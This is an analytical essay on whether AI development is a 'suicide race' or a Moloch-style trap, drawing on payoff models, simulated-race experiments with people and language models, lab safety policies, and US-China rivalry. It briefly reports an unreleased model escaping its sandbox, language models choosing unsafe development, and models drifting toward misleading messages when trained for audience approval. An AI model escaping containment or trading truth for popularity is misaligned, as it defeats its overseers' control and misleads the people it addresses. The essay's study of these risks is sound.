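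In the second part of The Lever's interview, *The Race To Artificial Super Intelligence*, Tegmark called the China argument a "red herring" and said nobody would care whose AI had wiped them out. He compared it to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a mission to deflect an object headed for Earth turns back because people want the precious metals inside. He joked that racing China was like making sure the asteroid hits the United States first.

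Everything here depends on the second step. To see how much, suppose that a country which builds powerful AI and keeps control of it gets 100, while its rival gets 20. If the builder loses control, both get 0. If both countries stop, each gets 60. A country that races alone always finishes first, and two that race have equal chances. These numbers are made up, but they show how the choice changes with the chance of keeping control:

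| Chance that the winner keeps control | Both stop | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| 10% | 60 each | 10 for the racer, 2 for the other | 6 each |
| 80% | 60 each | 80 for the racer, 16 for the other | 48 each |

Tegmark's argument works at 0%. A country never does worse by stopping, and it does much better if its rival stops too. If the rival carries on, the country gets 0 whether or not it stops.

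At a 10% chance of control, a country whose rival races gets 6 by racing and only 2 by stopping, so whether it should stop now depends on what its rival does. Tan's players rush into his "suicide region" for a similar reason. But if both countries stop, each gets 60, which is more than it could get by racing, so this is a coordination game. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma only above 60%, when a country does better by racing against a rival that has stopped. Even a small chance of control is therefore enough to undermine the case for stopping alone, but both countries still do best by stopping together unless that chance is fairly large.

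"Moloch" and "suicide race" therefore describe different situations, although Tegmark uses both for AI. Competitors can't escape a multipolar trap just by understanding it, as the fish farmers found. In a pure suicide race, nobody gains by finishing, so competitors who understood this would have no reason to race.

An image from Tegmark's interview with Albergotti helps to reconcile the two. He said everyone is driving at full speed toward a cliff because there is a lot of money just past the edge, and thick fog hides the edge. A company can profit from each more capable model until it builds one it can't control, and it may not know beforehand which model that will be. Moloch explains why companies keep going despite this risk, and "suicide race" describes what happens if one of them loses control.

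### Could a careful leader keep control?

Two countries can have good reason to stop together without being sure of disaster, so the weakest objection to the second step is that it is only speculation. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) opens by noting, correctly, that a disaster we can imagine may never happen.

A better reply is that the danger is real but a careful leader could manage it. Controlling AI may be hard but not hopeless, and a country far enough ahead could use its lead to work on safety. If it stopped instead, a less careful rival might overtake it, or a dictatorship might succeed in controlling the AI and use it to dominate everyone else. The leading country also couldn't easily verify a rival's promise to stop.

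"Racing to the Precipice" gives this reply some support, because in its model, a leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is known to be. A plan to widen the lead could therefore also improve safety.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed such a plan in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He favored an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear, though perhaps temporary, advantage in powerful AI by developing it quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to advanced chips. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

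Tegmark answered within days in "The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion". He argued that the plan relies on somebody working out how to control AGI before the coalition builds it, and that nobody is on course to do so. If either side builds AGI without a solution, he argued, both lose. He proposed that countries compete instead over "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific purposes, such as curing diseases.

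Tegmark told Albergotti that many of the drivers racing toward the cliff expect the technology to make them so powerful at the edge that they can turn around and stop everyone behind them. In Bostrom's terms, they are counting on a decisive strategic advantage. But a driver who can't see the edge doesn't know how large a lead they need.

Amodei and Tegmark therefore disagree mainly about time. In the 2013 model, a team can always achieve complete safety by going more slowly. Tegmark thinks no one can achieve it yet, but he doesn't think control is impossible. In the Lever interview he said that superintelligence could be safe, though not if anyone built it within five years. Researchers would first have to make a machine understand human goals, adopt them, and keep them as it improved itself. If they succeeded, the second step would no longer hold, and the suicide race would turn back into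 an ordinary arms race that was worth winning. If development halted only until then, countries would still have to settle who gets to build the machine.

The policy analyst Dean Ball opposed a ban in a debate with Tegmark on the show Doom Debates. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast the debate as *Superintelligence*. The two first discussed the gap between their estimates of the chance of disaster, then turned to China. That order makes sense because what a country should do about a rival depends heavily on how likely disaster is.

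Tegmark also expects China to want control for its own reasons. He told Albergotti that the Chinese Communist Party had cracked down on its technology companies more than America had, and was terrified that one of them would build a superintelligence and overthrow the party. He said each government would first restrain its own companies and then negotiate with the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear war. In Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, a report from a technology conference, he predicts that the two powers will then push the rest of the world into a moratorium until someone solves the control problem.

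This is a reasonable guess about the party's interests, but it shows only that the party would keep such a machine away from private companies. A government that wants to stay in control might still build one itself if it believed its own scientists could manage it.

### From a pause to a ban

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Under the first condition, the ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that the second step of Tegmark's argument was wrong. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, about four times as many as signed the pause letter.

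The institute still talks about an AI race and still uses the word Moloch, which Tegmark had to explain to The Lever's listeners in 2023. It introduced its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 by warning that companies were racing to deploy AI and replace people in ever more roles. On September 29, 2026, it released a podcast episode titled *Visualizing Moloch*, with Tom Cozens, about a short film on the AI race.

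It is less clear whether Tegmark still uses either term. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026), a Ukrainian report from October 25 on his interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, says he instead describes superintelligence as a new species that can copy itself, with robots that clear land and build factories to make more robots. People keep horses because they are useful or likable, he says, but destroy ants that get in the way. If the robots wanted to cover California with data centers, they might treat residents who resisted as an obstacle. A single company with no competitors could also create such a species, so this danger doesn't depend on a race.

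## Are AI developers as trapped as the word suggests?

Tegmark's claim that no company can pause alone could mean that a company is under pressure to continue because it would lose something by holding back, such as customers, staff or its lead. Or it could mean the company is compelled to continue, because holding back would ruin it.

In Alexander's lake example, the farm owners are at first under pressure and later trapped. When one farm has switched off its filter, the other owners can keep filtering and only miss out on some extra profit. Once more than 700 farms have switched off their filters, an owner who keeps filtering loses money every month and will eventually go out of business. The evidence on AI mostly concerns pressure, as in the first case.

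### How people behave in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1; against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they tied.

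A winning or tied player then risked a setback that wiped out all its points. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The rules give these expected points to players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
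|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, there is no trap, because two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At 60% and 90%, both players lose heavily by racing, but a player can still gain by being reckless against a careful rival. In a nine-round game with a 90% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe once against a Safe rival would finish half a step ahead with only a 10% risk of a setback. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

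Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people who were generally more willing to gamble would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later.

When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players seemed to be more careful when ahead and less careful when behind, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. The title's claim about falling behind therefore has weaker support than the finding that people respond to their rivals. The study doesn't prove that falling behind or a rival's choice caused players to act as they did, because each choice depended on everything that had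 happened earlier in the game.

The risk was also private. A careful player had nothing to fear from a reckless rival except losing the race, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Sharing the risk might make people hold back for each other's sake, or it might make them careless because their own caution would protect them less, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. And since everyone in the experiment had a rival, it can't measure how much of the recklessness came from having one. It does show that people under identical rules made different choices, and that a rival's restraint tended to encourage restraint. (Han has received a grant from the Future of Life Institute to study this subject.)

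### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. All of them faced the same payoffs, so payoffs alone can't explain the spread.

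The prompt's description of the company's executive also made a large difference. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race among three to five players, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time if the executive was described as cautious and 63% of the time if the executive was described as risk-loving.

These results are exploratory, and some models may not have understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time, so its choices are poor evidence of strategy. Even for the stronger models, the experiment shows only how they respond to a prompt, while a company's board faces quite different consequences.

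*Moloch's Bargain* tests competition for audiences, not a race between laboratories. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience, with GPT-4o-mini playing twenty different characters, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. It gave these results:

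| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

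The paper's figure of a 188.6% increase in disinformation comes from Qwen's social media posts. But Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales.

The method resembles Alexander's account of competition, in which whatever wins survives. The models were told to stay truthful, but most of them still became less so. Yet the researchers chose to reward only popularity. A company could also check messages for false claims before training on them, even under pressure to skip that step, though its messages would probably lose some appeal.

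### What AI companies have promised and done

Two leading companies have safety rules that take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards the company requires for models capable of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

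Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Its last condition limits a race to the bottom. If two companies both obeyed it, neither could lower its standards to match the other's, because each would have to stay above the other. But a third developer with no such rule could still lead both to lower their standards almost to its own level.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had committed to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe, whatever its competitors did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company dropped that commitment without lowering any protections it already had. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. Semafor reported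 that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up its promise, then, because of what it expected competitors to do. The Allies' mistaken fear of a German atomic bomb shows that such expectations can be wrong.

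The new commitments depend on the competition, and they apply to models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it will delay work as needed to contain the risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

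The second commitment matches how a player behaves in a coordination game. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind. "Racing to the Precipice" predicts the most danger in that situation if everyone's capability is public. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt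 development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing load. OpenAI was also revising the framework, so the clause about rivals may not survive in its 2025 form.

OpenAI's pause shows that it had a choice, but it also had its own reasons to pause. A developer whose model breaks into other systems can expect to face many of the legal and public consequences itself, much like the players in the experiment who risked a private setback. The pause is therefore weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a danger that fell mainly on other people.

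It also didn't keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI had launched it by September 11, and demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported both this and a staff meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman also said that pacing development did not mean stopping it.

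On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Six days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed safety standards that all developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, they said the August pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. Losing ground is a real disadvantage, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that labs are unable to stop.

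### Are the United States and China racing?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race between America and China could end in three ways that America would regret: China might win, the rivalry might start a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. But they doubt that both countries are racing yet.

American leaders often talk as if AI developers are trapped. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended that the government fund a program to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb. In September 2026, President Trump still insisted that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has cited the danger of falling behind as a reason not to regulate. Yet the same government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which seems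 inconsistent with being in a race for survival.

Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's public behavior can't rule out a secret program, and because the country is at the forefront of AI in general, it might be able to start racing quickly. But a rival that isn't racing can't compel a country to race, and Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to begin.

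### Is competition as destructive as Alexander thought?

In "Moloch Hasn't Won", Mowshowitz objects that competition is rarely perfect. Alexander's traps destroy all other values only if any competitor who spends anything on them goes under. Most real companies and people have some slack, and they use it to keep things they care about. The blog Nintil criticizes Alexander's essay on similar grounds and adds that people often cooperate where a simple model predicts they won't.

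This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ruin is inevitable. OpenAI was able to pause because it had slack. But a race can be dangerous without perfect competition. Tan's model has only two players, and they rush because the prize for being first is large. People also usually learn to cooperate through repeated dealings, in which they can punish cheats and recover from mistakes, but there may not be another chance if someone loses control of a superintelligence.

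Institutions tend to decay, and Hanson argues that competition has been the only robust remedy because it lets better ones replace them. He objects that a Gardener that ended all competition would end this remedy too. But the remedy works only if some competitors survive the failure of others, and an AI catastrophe might leave none. His argument is stronger against a single world authority than against a safety standard, because companies can meet a standard and still compete, as drug companies do.

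Alexander himself wrote in 2023 that most technologies are not races. The pioneers of electricity and the car gained an advantage for a while, but others caught up, and nobody came to rule the world. He made an exception for AI that improves itself so fast that a small lead becomes decisive. Many people who want to race expect this, and Rendall and colleagues think the growing role of AI agents in building AI may be an early sign of it. However, an AI that improved so fast would also leave its makers very little time to correct a mistake, which would make winning the race harder to survive.

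Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in Time in May 2023 that it isn't rational to race if winning is likely to kill you. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far bank. Everyone might get across by walking carefully, but one person may start running for fear that someone else will. Her conclusion follows if developers agree that racing is that dangerous. But a developer that trusts its own safety work may think the danger is smaller, and one that is certain a rival will cause a disaster anyway may see no point in slowing down. The argument therefore gives developers a reason to compare their estimates of the danger and to find out what their rivals intend.

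### Can talk of a race help to cause one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race can help create one. Even if nobody is racing, a government that constantly hears about a race may expect its rivals to cut corners and decide to do the same. Such talk can also make cooperation look naive and discourage public debate about what AI is for.

Companies would compete for customers and investors whatever people called it, so rhetoric can't be the whole cause. Tegmark also uses the language of racing to argue for stopping. But expectations matter a great deal in a coordination game, and telling a developer that Moloch controls everyone implies that its rivals will not stop. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after seeing a rival do so. If people respond the same way when they expect a rival to choose Unsafe, a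 false belief that there is a race could start one.

### Does blaming Moloch excuse the people who race?

People still choose the steps that lead to an outcome nobody chose. Steve switched off his filter while every other fish farm was still running one, so he has much less of an excuse than an owner who does it after 700 others have. The pressure on that later owner may make the decision easier to understand, but it doesn't make it right.

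Anthropic argues that the world is safer with careful developers among the leaders than with only careless ones, not that it has no choice. That may be correct, but it is a judgment about consequences, and the company is responsible for making it well. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that blaming the February change on competitive pressure oversimplifies but "doesn't seem wrong". He also reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and both views can be true.

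The companies also have some influence over the pressure they face. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying that presents AI as a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Companies that lobby this way have a weaker claim to be trapped, just as a fish farmer who campaigned against fines for pollution could hardly say he had no choice but to pollute.

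Blaming individuals won't remove the trap. If a board dismissed a reckless chief executive, the successor would face the same competitors and investors. A binding rule would change the incentives for whoever held the job. Executives who say they can't slow down alone can still decide whether to support such a rule or lobby against it.
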